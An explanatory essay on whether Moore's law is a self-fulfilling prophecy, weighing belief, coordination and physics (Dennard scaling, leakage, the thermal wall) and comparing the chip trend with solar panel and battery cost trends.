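# Whether trends in computing progress depend on engineers' awareness of them

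## What the trend is and what it would mean for it to depend on awareness

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at about two years in 1975. The growth has lasted more than half a century, and for most of that time chip designers and manufacturers have known about the trend and used it in their planning.

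The cause of the trend in computing progress is hard to identify. Some engineers and historians think that chips improved on schedule largely because the industry believed in the schedule. Others think that physics, or competition and research spending, would have produced much the same trend even if nobody had noticed it. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a trend that depends on belief could falter when people stop believing in it.

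### Chips and the two forecasts

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Computers calculate and store data by turning very large numbers of them on and off. Until the 1960s, most manufacturers wired individual transistors and other components, such as resistors and capacitors, together by hand on a circuit board. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines these components in one piece of silicon. Fairchild announced its first silicon chip in 1961, with four transistors, and by 1965 it was preparing one with about 64 components, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

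In 1965, chips cost more than hand-wired circuits, and few customers besides NASA and the US military bought them. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that this would change. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past a certain number, however, flaws ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, and expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975.

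Moore drew the line through only five data points, as Laws notes in *Moore’s Law@50* (2015). He then extended it by ten doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024 and so turn 64 components into about 65,000. In a 2005 conversation with Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who coined the name “Moore’s law”, Moore recalled wanting to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap, and never expecting the projection to be at all exact (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005).

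The forecast nevertheless came close. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, about half the predicted number. That year Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth since 1959 to three causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these gave a 640-fold increase, while annual doubling over the period implied about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly reducing wasted space between components.

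Little wasted space remained. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, while the other two sources of growth would continue as before. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Moore's choice of which chips to count affects how steady the early trend looks, but he based the new forecast on a technical argument about where future gains could come from, not just on extrapolating the trend.

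### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval follows the formula

P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/T)

where P0 is the starting amount, t is the number of years since the start and T is the doubling time. When t equals T, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. When t equals 2T, it has quadrupled.

For example, Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor (a chip that carries out a computer's instructions) at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is a 25-million-fold increase, or about 24.6 doublings in 50 years, which gives a doubling time of 2.03 years. Because small differences in doubling time add up over decades, the formula with T set to exactly 2 would give about 77 billion transistors for 2021, a third more than the actual figure.

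On an ordinary chart this growth looks like a flat line that suddenly shoots upwards. Engineers therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiplications, so that the step from 1,000 to 10,000 takes up as much height as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows what happens:

log2 P(t) = log2 P0 + t/T

The right-hand side grows by 1/T every year, so the plot is a straight line with slope 1/T. A shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. A doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of 41% a year, the rate that the Computer History Museum's *Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years* gives for the largest commercial microprocessors between 1971 and 2015.

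### Component count, speed and price-performance

Moore's forecasts concerned the number of components on a chip. People also use the name "Moore's law" for growth in the speed of computers and in price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. These quantities are easily confused. For example, the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months came from David House, an Intel executive, and described chip performance. In *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview in Scientific American, Moore denied ever having said 18 months.

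For several decades the confusion did little harm, because the measures rose together. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, a relationship that engineers call Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors and executed 60,000 instructions a second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, reports that four decades later microprocessors had billions of transistors and more than 4 million times the performance. The doubling times were similar but not identical. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that the computational capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009.

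In the early 2000s, the speed of a single task began to lag behind the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage with each denser manufacturing process. Shrinking a transistor stopped making it both faster and more efficient, but the number of transistors kept growing. Rupp explains in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that designers used the additional transistors to add cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. More cores help with work that a programmer can divide up, but do much less for a task that has to run in sequence. Someone who judged Moore's law by the speed of a single task would have seen it weaken years before someone who counted transistors.

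Price-performance can be even more uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. That average is close to the classic trend's rate, but price-performance barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the designer Nvidia.

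Engineers' knowledge of a trend may well affect these measures to different degrees. A company can plan a transistor count years ahead and assign people to reach it. The price of a given amount of computation also depends on demand, the seller's profit margin and which chips are for sale that year, and no engineering team controls all of those.

### What a self-fulfilling prophecy is

Moore told Scientific American that the law had in one respect become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The term comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it mainly with a fictional bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings. Their queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.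 The depositors' belief in the rumour made it true, although it was false when it started.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, with the new behaviour making the belief come true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. The dispute about Moore's law is largely about whether chip progress depends on what people believe about it, as a bank's failure can, or is unaffected by their beliefs, like the comet's orbit.

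The definition needs adjusting to fit Moore's forecast, because nobody can show that the forecast was false in 1965 in the way that the rumour about the bank was. Perhaps the number of components on a chip would have doubled every year whatever anyone thought. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs replaces the requirement of falsehood with a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The bank would have survived if depositors had trusted it, so their belief caused the failure. A patient who recovers because of morphine would have recovered just as well without expecting to, so the expectation did not cause the recovery.

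Biggs adds that in a strict self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the people involved do not realise that their own belief is producing the result. This separates it from a convention such as driving on the left in Britain, where each driver keeps left because the others do, and everyone understands why. The chip industry meets Biggs's condition only in part. Chip executives have spoken openly about their own role in keeping Moore's law going, which makes it look more like a convention. But the historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, observes that the same people experience the law as imposed on them, because each assumes that partners and competitors will keep to it. Discussions of technology usually use the term more loosely than Merton or Biggs do, to mean a prediction that comes true partly because people believe it and act on it, and that meaning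 is the useful one here.

### The question as a counterfactual

Biggs's test makes the dispute about what would have happened to chips after 1965 if engineers had kept inventing, companies had kept competing and customers had kept buying, but nobody had ever plotted the curve.

Three questions about this history can have different answers. The first is whether there would have been a trend at all, meaning roughly exponential growth for decades. The second is whether the trend would have had the same slope. The third is whether it would have been as regular, with the points lying as close to the line.

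The slope of the trend usually gets too little attention. Over half a century, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 34-million-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows about 100,000-fold. Both trends are exponential and would look like straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but the first produces more than 300 times as much growth. A person who says that Moore's law "would have happened anyway" could mean that the same doubling time would have occurred, or only that growth would have been exponential at some slower rate. Awareness could also make the line less steep, because a company that regards the customary pace as good enough might hold back an improvement it could have sold earlier.

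Awareness could also make progress more regular without changing its average rate. For instance, toolmakers and chipmakers might use a shared forecast or a roadmap (a published industry schedule of technical targets) to have their parts of the next generation ready in the same year. Without the forecast, the same advances might arrive in irregular bursts. In that case, only the trend's steadiness would depend on awareness.

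Awareness here means knowledge of the trend itself, not the general wish to build better machines. The two are easy to confuse because they occur together. Moore, for example, mentioned both the trend and competition when he told Scientific American that people put in the effort because they know they must stay on the curve to remain competitive. A company can compete without knowing the trend by looking at a competitor's current product and trying to beat it, as makers of cars and razors do. Knowing the trend also lets it estimate how good the competitor's product will be in four years and start work now on something to match it. The former Intel chief executive Craig Barrett came closer to describing awareness alone in 2002, in a remark that Laws quotes, when he called Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". But Intel had plenty of rivals at the time,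 and the remark doesn't show what its engineers would have achieved without the expectation.

Evidence on whether the trend depends on awareness has to come from history, in particular from periods when few people knew of the trend and from occasions when the industry changed its target. In principle, an experiment could settle the question, much as medical researchers measure the placebo effect by telling some patients that an inert substance is a painkiller and comparing them with untreated patients. But that would require convincing half the world's chipmakers of a false version of Moore's law, which nobody can do.

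There are three competing explanations for the trend. According to the first, shared belief sustains it, because companies that expect a certain pace invest and coordinate to achieve it. According to the second, the trend comes from the technology itself, because the physics of making things smaller allows a long series of similar gains in any society that pursues them. According to the third, it comes from markets and effort, because demand, accumulated production experience and growing research budgets would have driven progress whether or not anyone had plotted the trend.

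Their supporters do not always contradict one another, since they are often talking about different features of the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly, for example, argues in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* that exponential progress in chips was inevitable once engineers began to miniaturise circuits, but that its doubling time depends on the surrounding economy.

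## The view that shared belief keeps the trend going

Some of the engineers who knew the chip industry best thought that Moore's law held because people believed in it. Carver Mead, who had named the law, said that it was "really about people's belief system" and denied that it was a law of physics. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller 1996) also quotes a 1992 talk in which Mead described how the belief spread. Mead recalled that Moore's early observation "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". He and a few others then calculated that it could, which gave a wider group permission to believe the same. Once the trend had lasted for two or three more chip generations (each a step to a denser manufacturing process), engineers would count on another couple without knowing how to build them.

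Moore agreed in 1996, pointing to a roadmap published by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, which scheduled a new chip generation every three years. He said everyone in the industry understood that a company would fall behind if it strayed from that curve, "so it sort of drives itself". Chris Mack argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable and that engineers and companies had kept it going by their own efforts.

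In *The decline of unfettered research* (1995), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described how managers used Moore's law. He wanted to explain why companies had stopped letting scientists choose their own problems. Managers had once hoped that a gifted researcher would find an idea that put the company far ahead. In Odlyzko's caricature of the new attitude, "you and your 999 colleagues" have 18 months to double the performance of the company's microprocessors, or you lose your job.

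Managers could set such a target because they knew roughly what meeting it would take. Texas Instruments, Motorola, Intel, IBM and Toshiba had all kept up with Moore's law, and none had got far ahead for long. The curve also changed which inventions seemed worth pursuing. If chips double in performance every 18 months, an idea that makes them 25% faster is worth about six months of ordinary progress. An idea that would take longer than that to fit into a product was not worth pursuing.

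These accounts are good evidence that companies set their targets by the curve, but weaker evidence that the targets changed the result. The close race Odlyzko described fits a shared target, but it would also occur if every company bought its equipment from the same suppliers and faced the same physical problems.

### How a forecast becomes an obligation

Sociologists have tried to explain how a forecast comes to influence people in this way. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises about a technology turn into requirements for the people who develop it. The account of Moore's law in Disco and van der Meulen (2009) suggests how this could happen with chips. Once a maker of calculators or compact disc players decides to develop a product that needs a chip of the predicted capacity, a late chip disrupts that company's plans. Laboratories therefore put in extra effort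 whenever they seem likely to miss the predicted date, and governments offer subsidies to help firms keep up. On this account, the law holds because everyone judges their own and each other's work against it, and the technical procedures for making chips cannot explain why it holds.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie makes a more careful version of the argument in *Knowing Machines*. Economists had described steady patterns of improvement as "natural trajectories". MacKenzie worried that this made technology sound like a thrown stone, which a person sets in motion but which then follows a path set by physical forces alone. A pattern of technical change has momentum, he wrote, but "never momentum of its own". It persists partly because engineers and investors expect it to and plan accordingly.

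MacKenzie's main evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that their speed would grow about tenfold every five years, doubling about every 18 months. They used this estimate to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that the design began with a decision to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert advised that faster components would make it about four times as fast, and the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work in parallel.

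In this case the supercomputer target clearly came before the design, but it accounts for at most two-fifths of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, because the designer took the fourfold gain from chips as given. MacKenzie also could not interview Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer, or the designers of the Japanese machines, and inferred from other evidence that they reasoned in a similar way.

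The expected rate limited designers as well as motivating them. A more ambitious speed goal brought a greater risk of failure and a higher cost, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. The customary tenfold gain gave designers and their financiers a shared idea of what was realistic, so they aimed for that rather than the fastest machine they could imagine. In *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) similarly complain that the chip industry does not expect greater performance or more inventive designs because it does not ask for them. No one knows how much progress chipmakers may have lost this way.

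MacKenzie's most telling examples are trends that some of the people involved did not want. Some people thought more accurate nuclear missiles would be dangerous because they might make a first strike more tempting. But they assumed accuracy would improve anyway, so they did not oppose the work, and their silence helped it go ahead. Firms have likewise mechanised because they expected competitors to do so, even though their workers feared it and their managers were sometimes reluctant. These cases help to separate the effect of believing in a trend from the effect of wanting better machines.

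### Why companies need to move together

In *Processes of entanglement*, Rip uses the term "anticipatory coordination" for cases where organisations act on their expectations and their plans fit together as a result. The chip industry, one of Rip's examples, has an unusual need for such coordination. A chipmaker that wants to move to a denser process needs lithography machines that print finer patterns, materials that can hold those patterns, design software that can handle more transistors, and customers whose products will use the new chips. Other firms do much of this work, and they have to start years before the first sale.

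If the lithography machine is late, the chipmaker has paid for a factory it cannot use, and if it is early, the toolmaker has spent heavily on something nobody is ready to buy. The sums at stake have also grown. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb cited in The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

A public forecast gives all these firms the same date to aim for. The Technium quotes Raj Gupta, chief executive of the materials company Rohm and Haas, as saying that suppliers learned from the industry's roadmap what performance their materials would need and by when. Firms further from the factory planned in the same way. *We still need unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995) mentions development project leaders who needed a twofold or fivefold gain in performance before they could finish. They saw no technical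 barrier because they were sure they could soon buy the improvement on the open market.

Software companies also wrote programs for the faster machines they expected. Schaller reports that Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million by the mid-1990s. Larger programs gave buyers a reason to want faster processors, and that demand made it safer for chipmakers to invest in them.

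A simple example shows why confidence matters. Suppose a chipmaker and a toolmaker must each choose between a new generation every two years and one every three, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell of the table is the chipmaker's payoff, and the second is the toolmaker's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Toolmaker: two-year cycle | Toolmaker: three-year cycle |
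|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker: two-year cycle | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Chipmaker: three-year cycle | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both firms are on the two-year cycle, neither gains by slowing down alone, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. If both are on the three-year cycle, neither gains by speeding up alone, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Both arrangements are therefore stable, and the firms could stay on the slower cycle for decades even though both would earn more on the faster one.

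Let p be the probability, in the chipmaker's view, that the toolmaker will choose the two-year cycle. The chipmaker's expected payoffs are then

two-year cycle: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

three-year cycle: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

The two-year cycle is better when 4p is greater than 3 − p, or when p is greater than 0.6. A chipmaker that thinks its partner is equally likely to go fast or slow expects a payoff of 2 from the fast cycle and 2.5 from the slow one, so it goes slow. If it is 80% confident that its partner will go fast, it expects 3.2 from the fast cycle and 2.2 from the slow one, so it goes fast.

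The toolmaker faces the same calculation, so a public target helps. If only the chipmaker has seen a forecast of two-year cycles, it has little reason to think the toolmaker will act on it. If both firms have seen the forecast, and each knows the other has, both can more easily pass the 60% threshold.

The problem gets harder with more partners. Suppose the chipmaker's fast cycle pays off only if four suppliers and customers all go fast, with the payoffs otherwise unchanged. If the chipmaker gives each of them an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, which is just enough to justify going fast. At 85% each, the chance falls to 52%, and the chipmaker goes slow. A small loss of confidence across an industry could therefore slow it down a lot.

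Chips keep getting denser in both stable outcomes. Coordination through belief can explain the trend's slope and regularity, but not why the trend exists.

How much of the slope shared belief explains depends on the real payoffs, which are much harder to know than the ones in the table. If the payoff for going fast together were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would drop to about 27%, and firms would probably choose the two-year cycle with or without a famous forecast. Firms can also coordinate by other means, such as a contract between a chipmaker and its main toolmaker. But contracts become cumbersome when dozens of firms depend on one another, while a forecast that everybody already knows takes almost no effort to use.

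### Fear of rivals and permission to believe

Moore's remark about companies falling behind, like the threat in Odlyzko's caricature, is about rivals. A firm wants its partners to be fast but would be happy for its rivals to be slow. It may also have to move fast whatever its rivals do. The Shape of Code points out that the first company to halve the size of a transistor could make twice as many microprocessors, each running twice as fast, and charge more for them even though they cost less to make.

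Knowing the trend only adds an estimate of how fast rivals will improve. Schaller quotes an industry watcher who called Moore's law a "technological barometer" because it predicts that competitors will have twice today's processing power in 18 months.

Coordination and rivalry should lead companies to react differently to bad news. A chipmaker that learns its toolmaker will be a year late has a reason to slow down too. If it learns that a rival will be late, it has a chance to get ahead. If the whole industry announced a slower schedule, the need to coordinate would help keep firms on it, while rivalry would tempt them to move faster than it.

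Permission to believe, in Mead's sense, affects what engineers attempt. A company that expects to reach a physical limit with the next chip generation will not pay for research on the one after. In 1967 Moore asked Mead how small transistors could become. According to Bits&Chips, people commonly assumed that shrinking transistors would make them work worse, but Mead's calculations indicated that it would make them work better. He took this result and Moore's latest plots to electronics companies, universities and the military. If mistaken pessimism would otherwise have stopped the research, correcting it affected whether the trend continued as well as its pace.

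But part of what Mead presented to his audiences was a physical calculation that an engineer could have done without ever having heard of Moore's law. According to The Technium, the computer scientist Doug Engelbart had already suggested at a conference in 1960 that circuits might improve as they shrank. Belief in the trend itself played a clearer role later, when engineers trusted that future generations of chips would arrive on time because earlier ones had, even though they did not know how to build them.

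### Where belief stops working

A shared target can only help firms choose among schedules that are technically possible. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the engineers can't manage a two-year cycle, so two firms that attempt it together earn 1 each instead of 4. Even a firm that is certain its partner will go fast would then choose to go slow, because it expects to earn 2 that way rather than 1.

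The chip industry has had failures of this kind. When Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he expected the number of components per chip to keep doubling every year for a few more years, helped by a tightly packed type of memory chip called a charge-coupled device. These chips proved too sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as a product. Mollick (2006) recounts that the pace therefore slowed almost at once, and chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted.

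A later case involved extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses shorter-wavelength light to print finer patterns. The industry expected to have it as early as 2004. In 2015, Mack reported that chipmakers were still waiting and that many had turned to double patterning, a stopgap that takes twice as long as printing a pattern in a single step. The industry's expectation may have helped sustain investment in the new machines, but it did not make them ready on time.

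MacKenzie accepts that many widely held predictions about technology prove false, and that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. Rip observes that roadmaps have become fashionable for new technologies in general but that many of them "remain paper exercises", so publishing a schedule is not enough to keep a trend going. He also dates the self-fulfilling effect in chips only from the late 1970s, so on his account something else must have produced the rapid growth of the 1960s.

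Mollick argues that people revised the law as the industry changed, so a series of different forecasts came to look like one accurate prediction. If a forecaster lowers a forecast because progress is slowing, the forecast matches the outcome even though belief in it didn't cause that outcome. Kelly, who thinks the trend originates in the technology, argues that battery makers had just as much to gain from believing in rapid doubling, yet batteries improved far more slowly than chips.

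## The view that the trend lies in the technology

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired magazine, thinks that belief can change the pace of a trend but cannot create one. His essay in The Technium begins with a chart the US Air Force drew in 1953 of the fastest aircraft's speed since the Wright brothers. The trend implied that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years, although nobody knew how to build one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Air Force's belief in its chart can hardly explain why a secret foreign programme succeeded.

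The forecast held only because rockets took over from aircraft, whose speeds soon levelled off. The speed record for jet aircraft dates from 1976. Still, the example illustrates the kind of progress Kelly is looking for, which stays on a curve whether or not the people responsible for it know about the curve.

### Kelly's arguments

Kelly's main objection to the belief explanation is that batteries have improved slowly, and the same objection applies to solar panels. Investors and customers would gain billions of dollars if panels halved in cost every two years, so plenty of people would be eager to believe in such a law. Yet when Kelly wrote, in about 2009, panels were improving far more slowly than chips. He rejects the usual explanation that chemistry holds these technologies back, because making chips is also largely chemistry.

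Kelly then compares technologies that developed under the same financial system and engineering culture. By his figures, the power of processors doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16 months. At those rates, memory improves about 12 times as much as processors over 20 years. He concludes that the difference must come from the technologies themselves.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of belief. Processor designers and memory designers may have had different expectations. The two figures also measure different things, since a processor's power depends on how cleverly its designers use the transistors as well as on how many fit on the chip.

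Kelly's third argument is that exponential progress is rare and occurs mostly where engineers can make things smaller. He collected examples with doubling times between 8 and 30 months, and all of them involved working at a small scale. The fuel economy of car engines and the hardness of steel show no similar progress. He thinks this is because making things bigger or faster takes more energy, whereas storing and moving information takes very little.

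In 1975 Moore extrapolated the diameter of wafers, the discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips, and got nearly two metres by 2000. Wafers reached 300 millimetres. The companies that kept shrinking transistors did not enlarge wafers at anything like the same rate. But Moore had offered the two-metre figure to show how ridiculous extrapolation can be, so the example doesn't show an industry believing in a trend and failing to achieve it.

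Kelly also asks what would happen if everyone announced that Moore's law was over. He thinks a single maverick company could push ahead and restart the race. IBM scientists predicted in both 1978 and 1988 that the law had only ten years left, but it outlasted both predictions, so pessimism at one leading company was evidently not enough to stop it. However, a maverick chipmaker would need toolmakers and materials suppliers who shared its optimism, and Kelly does not explain where they would come from.

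Denning (2017) also calls the self-fulfilling explanation "too weak", because exponential growth appears in whole computer systems and markets as well as in chips. This adds only a little to Kelly's case, since better chips are part of why systems improve.

Kelly gives several examples to support his concession that the economy affects the slope. One comes from Larry Roberts, the main architect of the early internet, who found that the cost of communications halved every 79 months until US deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. New fibre-optic technology arrived around the same time, so deregulation can't be the only cause of the faster decline. Kelly also mentions that IBM deliberately changed its pace of improvement in disk drives.

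He guesses that a communist world would have had its own Moore's law, perhaps a slower one. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (Van Gerven, 2023) draws the same conclusion about isolated Soviet engineers, based on the work of Walden Rhines, a former chip-software executive who attributes the trend to the experience curve. The real Soviet chip industry can't settle the question because it copied many Western designs.

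Kelly's concession seems to conflict with his comparison of processors and memory, because if two technologies in the same economy improve at different rates, the technology must affect the slope too. Both claims can be true if the technology determines which products improve fastest and the economy speeds up or slows down all of them.

### What happens when a transistor shrinks

The physical argument for Kelly's view is that smaller transistors work better. In the type of transistor used in most chips, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a short channel beneath it. Shortening only the channel weakens the gate's control over the current, so the transistor no longer switches well.

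Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this problem. An engineer divides the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor. The engineer must also multiply the concentration of dopants, which are impurities that control how silicon conducts, by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same strength, so electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter distance.

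Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with a factor of five, which shortened the channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. The small transistor's current followed nearly the same curve as the large one's after they adjusted the scales of the graph by the same factor.

A single chip generation is a smaller step, which usually multiplies dimensions and voltages by about 0.7. Each transistor's current and capacitance (the charge it needs per volt) fall by the same factor. The table gives the results.

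| Quantity | Calculation | New value, if the old value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Delay, the time it takes to switch | capacitance × voltage ÷ current = 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current = 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Power density, or power per unit of area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 | 1 |

About twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.43 times as often. But the chip gives off no more heat, because each transistor uses half as much power. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes this constant power density as critical to the progress of microprocessors. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains that if engineers kept adding transistors without reducing the heat from each one, the chip would eventually melt.

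Shrinking makes transistors faster, but a signal takes just as long to travel along a shrunken wire, because the thinner wire's higher resistance cancels the advantage of its shorter length. Dennard and colleagues warned that this would make it hard to benefit from the faster transistors when signals had to cross long distances on a chip.

Engineers could discover all this without knowing about Moore's law. The Computer History Museum's *1974*, a page on the history of scaling, includes a report on scaling principles that Thomas Stanley wrote in 1962, three years before Moore's article. But expectations played a part at IBM. Dennard (1981) recalled that a small group there began its work in 1970 to take advantage of potential advances in lithography. Like the engineers Mead described, the group was preparing for tools that did not yet exist, although its confidence in better tools need not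 have come from Moore's curve.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chipmakers did not always follow Dennard's rules even when they could. According to the National Research Council, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s because the systems around the chips required it. Transistor dimensions shrank by a factor of about four in this period. By the council's formula, shrinking that far at a constant voltage while clock speeds rise by the same factor makes power density 16 times as high. Companies later lowered the voltage, but by the mid-2000s they were running into a physical obstacle that Dennard's group had identified in 1974.

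A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. How fast it grows depends mainly on temperature, and making the transistor smaller doesn't slow it. In a typical chip, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts raises the leakage roughly tenfold. Shrinking a transistor by the usual factor of 0.7 and reducing its threshold from 0.4 to 0.28 volts would therefore multiply its leakage by about 16.

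In principle, cooling the chip could solve this. Its absolute temperature would have to fall by the same factor as the voltage, from about 300 kelvin at room temperature to 210 kelvin, or −63°C. Dennard and colleagues pointed out that cooling would also change how easily electrons move and so upset their other rules. They wrote that engineers would have to accept the problem in chips that run at room temperature.

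Leakage hardly mattered while thresholds were around 2 volts, because it was tiny. Once thresholds had fallen to a few tenths of a volt, lowering them further would have wasted too much power. Designers then had to keep the supply voltage up as well, because a transistor switches quickly only if the supply is well above the threshold.

A simple formula shows why this ended the growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

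capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

If engineers shrink the dimensions by 0.7 and raise the clock speed by 1.43 but leave the voltage alone, each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Since twice as many fit into the same area, power density doubles. Five such generations would multiply it by about 35. Even if the clock speed stayed constant, power density would rise by 43% per generation.

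The University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series* dates the resulting "thermal wall" at Intel and its competitor AMD to around 2004. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached only 6.2 gigahertz, but they would have passed 600 gigahertz if the old trend had continued.

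The physical explanation works well for clock speed. Chipmakers still wanted faster processors, and decades of experience had led them to expect more speed, but neither the desire nor the expectation helped once the voltage stopped falling.

Transistor counts are a harder case, because they kept growing at close to the old rate after shrinking had lost much of its physical benefit. Smaller transistors still cost less, which gave companies a reason to continue, but an industry following a shared schedule would have continued too.

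### What solar panels and batteries have done since

Kelly was wrong to say that solar panels were not getting exponentially cheaper. A shortage of purified silicon had kept their prices high for several years before he wrote, which made the longer trend hard to see. According to Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price of panels fell from $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. It fell by 12% a year on average, halving about every 5.3 years. By 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly $0.10 a watt.

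Batteries have a similar record. Our World in Data reports that the price of lithium-ion cells fell from about $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 to $181 in 2018, halving every five years. The research firm BloombergNEF, which tracks complete battery packs, put the average price at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Kelly's claim was about batteries' power density, which has indeed improved much more slowly than chips have.

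So Kelly can't refute the belief explanation by pointing to industries without an exponential trend. Only the difference in slope still supports his argument. Over 50 years, a price that halves every five years falls about 1,000-fold, far less than the 34-million-fold gain from doubling every two years.

There is a good physical reason for the difference. A solar panel has to collect energy from sunlight, which delivers only about 1,000 watts to each square metre of ground. Commercial panels already convert more than a fifth of that into electricity, so their efficiency can't double three more times. A battery needs enough material to hold its charge. A transistor in a processor only has to switch a signal on and off, which it can do with a tiny fraction of the material in early transistors.

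The same comparison weakens Kelly's claim about miniaturisation. If panels and batteries become exponentially cheaper without shrinking, an exponential trend does not require shrinking. Accumulated production experience might explain why all three technologies improve exponentially, while miniaturisation makes the trend in chips unusually steep. This almost reverses Kelly's division, in which the technology makes the trend inevitable and the economy determines its slope.

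The record of solar panels also gives little support to the explanation that belief drives the trend. A solar company that had expected costs to halve every two years would have been badly disappointed.

### Room for improvement and the pace of improvement

Dennard's rules describe the gains from shrinking a transistor, but not how long the shrink will take. Scaling a transistor's length and width by 0.7 roughly doubles the number that fit in a given area, whether it takes two years or ten. The same physics is therefore compatible with many different rates of progress.

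Physics puts a rough limit on the total number of doublings. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres. Shrinking a transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to that length would reduce the transistor's area about 85-million-fold, or about 26 doublings. No real transistor could be that small, so the true limit is lower. But 26 doublings could take about 53 years if each took two years, or about 79 if each took three.

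Physics also helps explain why each generation offered about the same percentage improvement as the one before. Dennard's rules worked much the same way for large transistors as for fairly small ones. But for the trend to be exponential over time, the generations also had to arrive at regular intervals, even though each was harder to achieve than the last.

Kelly writes that chips improve exponentially "as constant linear effort is applied". This is hard to reconcile with the rising cost of chip factories that Rock's law describes. If companies kept the pace steady by spending more and more, the steady pace depended at least partly on that spending.

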